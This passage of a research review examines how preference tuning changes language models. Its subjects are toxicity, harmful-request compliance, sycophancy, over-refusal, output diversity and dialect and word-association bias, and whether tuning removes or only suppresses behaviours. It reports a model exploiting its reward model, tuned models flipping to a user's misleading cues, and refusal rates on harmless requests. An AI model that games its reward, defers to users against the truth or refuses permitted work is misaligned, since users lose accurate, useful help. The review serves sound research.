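A reward model's errors give the language model the wrong target. Suppose clever wording leads the reward model to give an abusive reply a reward of 1.5 instead of −2. Tuning would then raise that reply's probability from 30% to 46% with β = 1, and to 61% with β = 0.5. The weaker penalty, which almost eliminated abuse when the rewards were right, now increases it more. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from such errors grows exponentially as the errors grow or the penalty shrinks. Averaging the rewards from several models helps if their errors are independent, but not if they all make the same ones.

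Reflection reports this problem in an early version of its recipe, where Beam's conversational quality peaked and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its reward model. The reward model also gave longer replies higher scores, so Reflection subtracted a penalty for length. It describes fresh human judgements of the latest model's replies as its main defence, because earlier labels don't cover faults the model has only just learned.

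The formula also treats each request separately, as if training had covered all of them. Real training covers only a sample, and behaviour on other requests depends on how the model generalises. Le and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to refuse particular harmful requests can fail when the wording changes. Models can also apply what they learned too broadly. After Reflection trained Beam on customer-service tasks that required asking the user for missing details, Beam began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

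Even with the right rewards and requests, training may stop well short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each distance from the starting model and compared it with what common methods achieved on a safety task and a summarisation task. GRPO, DPO and PPO (an older reinforcement learning method) all fell well short. Generating many replies and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit, but at the greatest distance this required nearly 10,000 replies per request. The models had 1 billion and 7 billion weights, so the gap may differ for larger ones.

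*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the pre-trained model. If so, what a model learns depends heavily on how fast each behaviour changes before training stops.

Reflection models that speed with an equation adapted from population genetics:

dL/dt ≈ 2kgs(1 − s)

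Here s is the share of replies that show a behaviour, L is its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), and k is a constant of the training recipe. The advantage g is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. A behaviour with a negative g becomes rarer, but the change slows as s falls, because the model produces the behaviour less often and so receives a low reward for it less often. If g stays the same, reducing a fault from 1% of replies to 0.1% takes more than nine times as long as reducing it from 10% to 1%. A related equation for total reward, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 training runs fairly well (correlation 0.79). If the equation for behaviours also holds for rare faults, tuning that stops early will correct common faults much more thoroughly than rare ones.

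## The same model before and after tuning: toxicity, truthfulness and new faults

In theory, tuning makes bad replies rarer without eliminating them. To measure the reduction, researchers give the same test to a base model and its tuned version. The two models have the same size and pre-training, so these cannot explain a difference in their scores. Comparisons between different developers' models lack this control. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that developers also use different requests, judges and numbers of attempts.

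A released model has usually gone through several stages of tuning, so a single before-and-after comparison does not show which stage mattered. Developers often keep their tuning data secret, and their results vary widely. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the official tuned version of Mistral 7B complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests.

The format of the test also complicates the comparison. Tuned models are designed for a chat template, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, while base models are designed for plain text. Giving each model its usual format means that tuning is not the only difference between them, but giving both the same format puts one at a disadvantage. Other settings matter too. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with their written-out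 reasoning switched off and on. In the version with 1.7 billion weights, switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% without any change to the weights. A gap of a few points between a base model and its tuned version may therefore come from settings, but a gap of thirty points is much harder to explain that way.

### Toxic text and harmful requests

The first prominent comparison was between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues had both models continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts. When the prompt also asked for respectful text, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that request, it had no advantage. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because tuning had made it better at following instructions.

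InstructGPT also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of stereotypes, which compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences. When InstructGPT was told to be respectful, the gap between the two probabilities widened, whether or not the more probable sentence was the stereotyped one.

Zhang and colleagues found larger improvements in toxicity in two later models. These are the shares of openings that led to toxic text:

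| Model | Toxic openings, base | Toxic openings, tuned | Non-toxic openings, base | Non-toxic openings, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 62.79% | 20.33% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 79.26% | 21.67% | 4.67% |

The improvement after toxic openings looks modest partly because the measure counts an opening if even one of its continuations is toxic. If each opening had 25 continuations, all equally likely to be toxic, the toxic share of Llama's continuations would have fallen from about 16% to 4% after toxic openings, and from 0.9% to 0.1% after non-toxic ones. Tuning still reduced toxicity by a smaller proportion after toxic openings. In one continuation that Zhang and colleagues print, the model completes an insult and then declines to engage with that kind of language. Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024.

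In a more recent comparison, Latif and colleagues tested how OLMo 3 responds to requests for dangerous help. The model has 7 billion weights, and its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Its Instruct branch answers directly, while its Think branch writes out its reasoning first. Each copy gave one answer to each of about 436 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench collection and 1,200 from the AILuminate collection. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help.

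| Unsafe answers | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

The base model received plain text and the others a chat template, but this difference in formatting is unlikely to explain such large reductions by itself. Nearly all of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. DPO, the next stage, raised the rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed this. On SORRY-Bench, the increase from the fine-tuned model to the final Instruct model is only about four answers, which could be chance. On AILuminate it is about 60 answers, from roughly 58 to 118, so safety probably did decline there. No person checked the judge's labels.

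Latif and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 3 that had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The one trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, more than the base model did. A base model may look safer because it sometimes continues a harmful request with more requests instead of answering it. Training the model to be useful can remove this accidental protection. But the effect depends on the task, because the version trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers to only 10.3% of the requests. Tuning does not automatically make a model safer, so a developer who wants safety has to train and test for it.

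### Truthfulness and deference to the user

InstructGPT improved more on truthfulness than on toxicity. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found equally strong results on the questions that had not been selected to be hard for GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a document, where the request contained all the information needed, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

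False premises still easily misled InstructGPT. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated several theories. Its answers could also be too cautious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it generated the answer that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this caution arose because they had told raters to reward humility about the model's knowledge.

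Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong, is a more serious problem. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, measured it in five families of models. They asked multiple-choice questions normally, then repeated them with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, or a fake record of the model already choosing a wrong answer. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the wrong answer the cue suggested when the cue was present.

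| Model | Flips, base | Flips, tuned | Base as a share of tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

These counts exaggerate the difference. A model can flip only on questions it would otherwise answer correctly, and base models may answer fewer questions correctly, especially in a conversational format, which they have been trained on less. Gupta and colleagues also report rates for OLMo 2. The base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly, compared with 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The base model's rate was about 9% of the tuned model's, compared with 3.9% by count. Supervised fine-tuning still raised the rate about eleven-fold, before any preference training.

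The increase may come from the same change that makes a tuned model useful. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to use the words in a conversation as guidance on what to write, which could also make it more sensitive to irrelevant or misleading words. Gupta and colleagues cannot rule out such a general change in how models use context.

In the Qwen family, the base model flipped more often than the tuned one. Qwen's developers had used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter the pre-training text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the base model's flipping, but they could not test this. If they are right, the base model learned sycophancy from that text, so it isn't a true "before" version. The same problem could affect any recent base model whose training text includes chatbot output.

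The models in all five families are small, and they had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first. The results may not apply to a large model that works through a question before answering.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is hard to compare before and after tuning because clear, consistent refusals are mostly a product of tuning. Many detectors search for standard refusal phrases, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that base models don't reliably produce them. When a base model fails to answer a harmless question, it usually writes something else rather than refusing.

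Two common tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. Minder and colleagues used a judge model to label each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and reported the share of replies that were refusals of either kind. Judge models are more reliable than searching replies for refusal phrases. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) compared the two methods on 7,664 prompts from public tests. Phrase-matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judge models gave it 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway.

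Jordan tested six commercial models in August 2026 and counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models agreed it was one. The table includes OR-Bench's hard set and, for comparison, HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should usually refuse.

| Refusals written by the model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 59.7% |
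| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 98.4% |

Over-refusal has almost disappeared on XSTest but not on OR-Bench-Hard. In the last two columns, models that refuse more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more requests that only sound dangerous, which suggests that they still have trouble telling the two apart.

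The figures for Claude Opus 5 also show why researchers should separate a model's own refusals from those of other software. A classifier run by Anthropic blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts. Together, the model and the classifier would have left 23.6% of the harmless requests and 94.3% of the harmful ones unanswered. The classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal.

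Refusal rates can be far higher in particular fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7% of the time. The test had only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so the figure is weak evidence about biology questions in general. On the full set of prompts, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused less than 1% of the time. The difference comes more from developers' choices about risk than from any unavoidable effect of tuning.

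Whether over-refusal is acceptable depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that sound harmful. If tuning cut the rate of unsafe answers from 39.0% to 3.9%, as it did for OLMo 3 on SORRY-Bench, it would prevent about 350 unsafe answers. At the rates in the table for OR-Bench-Hard, it would also cause between 620 and 3,280 wrongful refusals. That could be acceptable if the 350 answers would have helped someone make a weapon, and unacceptable if they would only have been rude.

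### Less varied answers

Tuned models also tend to give similar answers to the same prompt. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this in the same OLMo 3 models that Latif and colleagues tested. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries, stories and questions about values. The researchers used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt.

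| Variety left, compared with the base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

Some of this loss is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes also stops producing varied wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it had come from eliminating errors. On a test of following detailed instructions, 83% remained.

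A judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the variety of the stories fell by 63%, even though their vocabulary became more varied. A single reader would probably prefer the tuned model, but when many people ask it for a story, they receive much the same one.

On questions about values, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety, but it didn't necessarily settle on one opinion. By a separate measure, its answers to the same question still tended to contradict one another, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence.

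In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls. They confirmed that some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, and found that the models poorly reflected the views of several groups, including people over 65. Ouyang and colleagues report that a small group of people shaped InstructGPT. Its raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, and the training requests came from customers on a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees.

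Researchers disagree about whether tuning creates this uniformity. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes it to tuning, based on a comparison of the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Each version answered every question ten times, and similar answers were grouped together. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58 after tuning, and the share of questions where all ten answers fell into one group rose from 1% to 28.5%. However, the grouping relied on shared pairs of words, so two differently worded versions of the same answer could count as different. More agreement on a factual question is also desirable if the shared answer is true.

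Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models probably learn to give uniform answers in pre-training and that tuning only reveals or strengthens this tendency. They got similarly uniform answers from base models through prompting alone. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning examples could amplify a model's convergence on an answer but not introduce it.

The two views can be reconciled. In the earlier example with three replies, the helpful one was already the base model's most likely reply, and tuning raised its probability from 50% to nearly 95% without adding any new reply. How much tuning narrows the range of replies depends on the training data. The Think model lost most of its variety when it was trained on the output of two other models. Instruct started from that fine-tuned Think model, and its variety partly recovered after further training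 on examples from a wider range of sources.

A model can lose variety without becoming safer. In the Instruct branch, DPO cut variety from 62% to 39% of the base model's level, and in the tests by Latif and colleagues, the same stage made unsafe answers more common.

### What newer tuning has improved

Preference training initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at several standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some ordinary pre-training into the tuning. This worked better than increasing the KL penalty, which lowered the reward and never fully restored performance on two of the tests.

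Newer recipes also address over-refusal directly. To tune Beam, Reflection trained a model, searched for requests that made it either help with harm or refuse something harmless, added those requests to the training data and repeated. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Think model scored 91.6 on XSTest after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and 90.9 at the end, so the later stages hardly changed its score. Jordan's very low refusal rates on XSTest are encouraging, but XSTest is an old, public test that developers can train for. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests, the same six models refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

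The evidence that sycophancy has declined comes mainly from developers. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports significant progress in reducing it. In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also reported more "wet blanket" replies. In Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking-related requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. These reports compare a tuned model with an earlier tuned model, so they can show that a fault has become less common, but not whether it is still more common than in the base model.

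## Tests of bias in tuned models: direct questions and indirect associations

If a user asks a tuned model whether Black people are more violent than white people, it will usually reject the idea. The same model may still connect "black" with weapons in a task that doesn't mention prejudice. Researchers therefore measure explicit bias directly, by asking the model for its opinion of a group, and implicit bias indirectly, by giving it some other task, such as sorting words, and looking at the pattern in its answers.

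Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, wrote pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they test an association directly or indirectly. A direct prompt asks how far the model agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The indirect prompt lists "revolver" and "wallet" and asks the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each colour word once. An unbiased model would never agree with the direct statement. The indirect prompt forces a choice, so an unbiased model would put "black" with the weapon half the time.

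The indirect format comes from the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Even people who support equality tend to be faster when unpleasant words share a category with a marginalised group. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a long dispute over what this result means. The traditional view is that the test detects personal attitudes people can't or won't express. A newer view is that it reflects which ideas often occur together in people's surroundings, whatever they personally believe. The newer view fits language models better, since they pick up such associations from web text.

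Tuning is more likely to correct explicit bias because raters can see it in a single reply. A single reply that recommends Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop looks harmless. The bias becomes visible only when the model keeps choosing men over women for such roles, and a rater who compares two replies to one request doesn't see that pattern.

### Judgements based on dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested models with tweets in African American English and versions of them in standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the researchers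 also asked the models about African Americans directly.

To study the effect of tuning, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a later model trained on human feedback. These were the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans or with the dialect:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
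| Dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of the adjectives from direct questions rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the adjectives from dialect rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The −0.22 comes from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The journal version omits the minus sign, but only the negative value fits the test statistic that both versions report.

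Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap between the two kinds of stereotype. The gap widened only because the direct answers improved; the judgements based on dialect did not become significantly worse. The comparison covers only nine prompts and one pair of models, which may differ in more than human feedback, so it could have missed a modest improvement in those judgements.

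Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% of African American English speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of standard English speakers. These averages include models as old as GPT-2, and no court decides cases this way. Dialect bias is a more realistic risk in software that screens job applicants' social media posts. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard English did not explain the results.

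They suggest that the bias survives tuning because common human feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Some tuning may also disadvantage African American English. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite a finding by Mire and colleagues that reward models often disfavour text in this dialect and are about 4% less accurate on it on average.

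Haq and Saldías also tested how two tuned models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, respond to the user's identity. The models refused more often when users said in standard English that they were Black. When the request was written in African American English, the models almost never refused, but their replies on subjects such as politics and religion were more negative. This suggests that the safeguards respond to explicit labels more than to dialect. However, the dialect request began with "Yo", so part of the effect may come from its casual tone.

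Dialect still affects newer open models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six tuned models. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The models also gave different sentiment labels to the African American English and standard English versions of a tweet in 15% to 53% of pairs. A preference for standard English is weaker evidence of prejudice than adjectives such as "dirty", because standard English is much more common in training text. The study tested no base models, so it can't show whether tuning strengthened or weakened the preference.

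### Word associations and decisions

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight tuned models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 did well on existing direct tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that the information was insufficient.

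The researchers then asked the models to label a list of words with one of two groups. In one response, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". In another, it assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy". The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype, and −1 means that every answer contradicts it. A model that labelled each subject at random would score 0.43 or more in about 9% of responses, so a single response like this is weak evidence. The race response is much less likely to be chance, since random labels would produce it once in 65,536 attempts. Over many responses, the models showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The bias was strongest for the word "black", weaker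 for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions that corresponded to the word lists. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to choose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It was less biased when it gave a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time. The models refused 20% of the decisions but none of the word lists, which suggests that an indirect task is less likely to trigger a refusal.

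For GPT-4, each one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This link may be weaker in ordinary use because the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt. GPT-4 made each decision just after labelling the words, and may have kept its decisions consistent with those labels. The researchers also acknowledge that the decisions closely resemble the word lists. A high word score therefore justifies testing a hiring tool for discrimination but is poor evidence of how much the tool discriminates.

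### One model before and after tuning

Bai and colleagues tested only tuned models. Sun and colleagues gave 9,232 prompts to both the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B to test whether the models linked "black" with unpleasant words, guilt and weapons.

| Stereotyped answers | Unbiased model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0% | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Indirect word pairing | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

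Tuning greatly reduced explicit bias and increased implicit bias. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the models in these tests always chose the most likely next token. If a model gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 51% on every prompt, it would score 100%. The tuned model's score of 91.4% therefore measures how often the stereotyped answer was the most likely one, but not how much more likely it was.

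The base model may also have scored closer to 50% because it was worse at the task. A model whose answers didn't depend on the content of the prompts would score about 50% on both tests. Tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, so it could make an existing association appear more consistently in its answers without strengthening it.

Sun and colleagues argue instead that the tuned model treats "black" and "white" in an ambiguous word list as colours, so the safeguards it learned for questions about race stay inactive.

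They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for "black" and "white" in the word lists, then inserted them into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their score is the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise for "race", averaged over layers. It was 0.188 for the tuned model and −0.022 for the base model, so tuning had shifted the words' meaning towards colour. When the lists used typically Black and white names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's score was −0.345, strongly towards race.

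Next, the researchers recorded activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the activations for the same two words in the lists. Stereotyped answers from the tuned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. This is good evidence that how the model interprets the words affects its answers, but 71.2% is still well above 50%, so interpretation doesn't account for all the bias.

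The evidence that inactive safeguards cause the bias is weaker. The tuned 8B model gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, so its safeguards were not working well there either. The contrast to be explained appeared in the 70B model. Even on direct questions, the tuned 8B model scored 0.005, compared with −0.051 for the base model, so tuning had not made it more likely to interpret the words as referring to race.

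Further training on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms reduced stereotyped word pairings from 97.3% to 42.4%. The one early-layer version also reduced stereotyped answers to direct questions, from 61.1% to 11.5%. But the example replies discussed unequal treatment and "corporate bias", so the model may have learned to bring up discrimination as well as to interpret the words differently.

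### Is it racial bias if "black" means a colour?

If the tuned model treats "black" as a colour, its answers may not be about people. English has long used "black" for bad things, as in "black mark" and "blackmail", and a model could learn to pair the word with "terrible" from such phrases alone.

Two of Sun and colleagues' own results support this objection. When the prompt told the tuned 70B model to consider the words purely as colours, it gave stereotyped answers 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without that instruction. When the prompt used names instead, the rate was 38.5%, which is below 50% and leans slightly against the stereotype.

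Sun and colleagues reply that they judge bias from the point of view of the person who sees the answer. An association counts as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the speaker claims they meant no harm. They compare the model to people who avoid mentioning race and so overlook unfair treatment.

This is a reasonable standard for what a public product should write, since a user who sees "black" next to "guilty" may well be hurt by it, whatever produced it. But the standard doesn't distinguish an association with a colour from a prejudice against people, and only the prejudice would lead a model to treat a Black job applicant unfairly. The result with names is more relevant to unfair treatment, and it shows no bias against Black people. It doesn't prove that the model has no such bias, because names also make it more obvious that the test is about race, which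 could activate the safeguards.

The study therefore shows that tuned Llama 3 pairs the word "black" with bad things more consistently than the base model does, but not that tuning made the model more prejudiced against Black people. The same objection weakens Bai and colleagues' strongest racial result, which also used the word "black", but not their gender results. It doesn't affect the dialect experiments, which used neither colour words nor names.

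Tuning does not increase bias on every indirect test. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. Completions from nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but this was true of only some of the tuned models.

### Seven tasks and nine kinds of bias

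Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested newer models on a wider range of biases, including caste, accent and country of origin. They gave seven tuned models about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks, and classified the tasks from explicit to implicit. They work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, so they may have a commercial interest in finding problems that standard tests miss.

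Their detailed results do not support, as a general rule, their summary's claim that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Some explicit tasks asked for a direct decision, such as which of two people from different castes should eat with the village elders. The models refused 16.1% of these on average, but when they answered, they chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time.

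| Stereotyped share of answers | Direct decisions | Average of explicit tasks | Average of implicit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 53.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 84.8% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 99.8% | 73.1% | 60.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 99.7% | 90.8% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 100% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
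| Kimi K2 | 100% | 78.3% | 83.1% |

Four of the seven models gave more stereotyped answers on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones. GPT-5.4-mini, Kumar and colleagues' clearest example of implicit bias, had the largest difference in the opposite direction.

The format of the question seems to matter more than how direct it is. In one implicit task, models chose a group to fill a blank, and all seven gave the stereotyped answer about 99% of the time. In another, they chose how a story should continue, and picked the stereotyped option 15% to 38% of the time. The researchers treat 50% as neutral throughout, but the story task offered three options, so random choice would give 33%.

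Some of the prompts also test knowledge of prejudice more than agreement with it. In one task, the model must assign people to jobs "based on common societal perceptions". In another, it must choose which of two people from different castes more plausibly "was asked not to touch anyone". A model that picks the person from the lower caste may be drawing on accurate accounts of discrimination.

The finding about refusals is stronger. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused negative descriptions more often than positive ones for all nine kinds of bias. They refused 13.6% of negative prompts and 3.4% of positive ones for race, and 8.7% and 1.0% for caste. A model might therefore refuse to choose which caste is "polluted" but still choose Brahmins, a high caste, as "pure". Even so, the models refused only a minority of the negative prompts.

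Kumar and colleagues also report stronger stereotyping on subjects with fewer published tests. The average share of stereotyped answers was 72.7% for caste and 71.1% for accent, each of which had one earlier test by their count. It was 60.6% for race, which had seven, and 58.1% for religion, which had four. In every model, the average for the six less-studied subjects was higher than the average for gender, race and religion. Some individual subjects were exceptions. Kimi K2, for example, gave more stereotyped answers about race than about caste.

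Developers may have put more effort into the biases that well-known tests measure, but the researchers acknowledge they can't establish this. The subjects may also not be comparable. Political bias had the highest average, at 83.8%, but linking a party with its own ideology is often accurate. The study didn't include base models, so it doesn't show how much tuning reduced each kind of bias.

### Reasoning before the answer

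Apsel and Jones tested whether writing out reasoning before answering changes a model's implicit bias, using Bai and colleagues' word lists for 15 stereotypes. They ran each list 50 times with and without reasoning and averaged the scores, where 0 means no bias.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
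| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the clearest, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. The small changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. Llama had no built-in reasoning setting, so they only prompted it to reason step by step.

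Reasoning does not seem to weaken word associations in general. When the researchers repeated the test with neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", reasoning made no significant difference in any model family. They suggest that reasoning may instead let a model apply values it learned in tuning, which cover race and gender but not verbs like "restore".

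This would also fit Sun and colleagues' account, since a model that works through a list of words may recognise that "black" could refer to people. Reasoning had the greatest effect on the link between race and guilt, and the least on words for skin tone such as "dark" and "light", which have many meanings unrelated to people. But Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning. Reasoning might have made the models fairer, or only helped them recognise a bias test and balance their answers. Testing the same models on realistic decisions, where the purpose of the test is less obvious, would help to show which happened.

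## Inside the tuned model: is the unwanted behaviour removed or only suppressed?

GPT-3.5 described African Americans favourably when researchers asked about them directly, but it judged people who wrote in African American English about as harshly as GPT-3 had. Tuning had suppressed the prejudice in direct answers without removing it. The same may be true of insults, dangerous instructions and other things that tuned models seldom write.

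Tuning has removed a behaviour if the model can no longer produce it without learning it again, and has only suppressed it if the model still can but seldom does. The reweighting formula predicts suppression, since under it bad replies become rarer but never impossible, but the formula describes an ideal result of tuning, not what happens to the weights.

Counting bad replies cannot show whether tuning removed the unwanted behaviour or only suppressed it. A model that gives no harmful replies to 1,000 test requests could still have a true harmful-reply rate of 0.3%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of giving none. It could also give harmful replies to kinds of requests that nobody tested.

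A better test is how much training it takes to bring the behaviour back. Suppose a model that never learned to insult people needs 5,000 examples to learn how. If a tuned model also needs 5,000, tuning removed the ability. If it needs only 50, the ability was probably still there. For a fair comparison, the two models must be alike in every other way, and such pairs are expensive to make.

Most researchers have therefore looked inside tuned models for whatever produced the behaviour before tuning. If they can bring the behaviour back by amplifying something already in the model, tuning had only suppressed it. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because the behaviour may be gone or the researchers may have amplified the wrong thing.

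### Toxic components in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, ran this test on GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Part of each of its 24 layers computes

output = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

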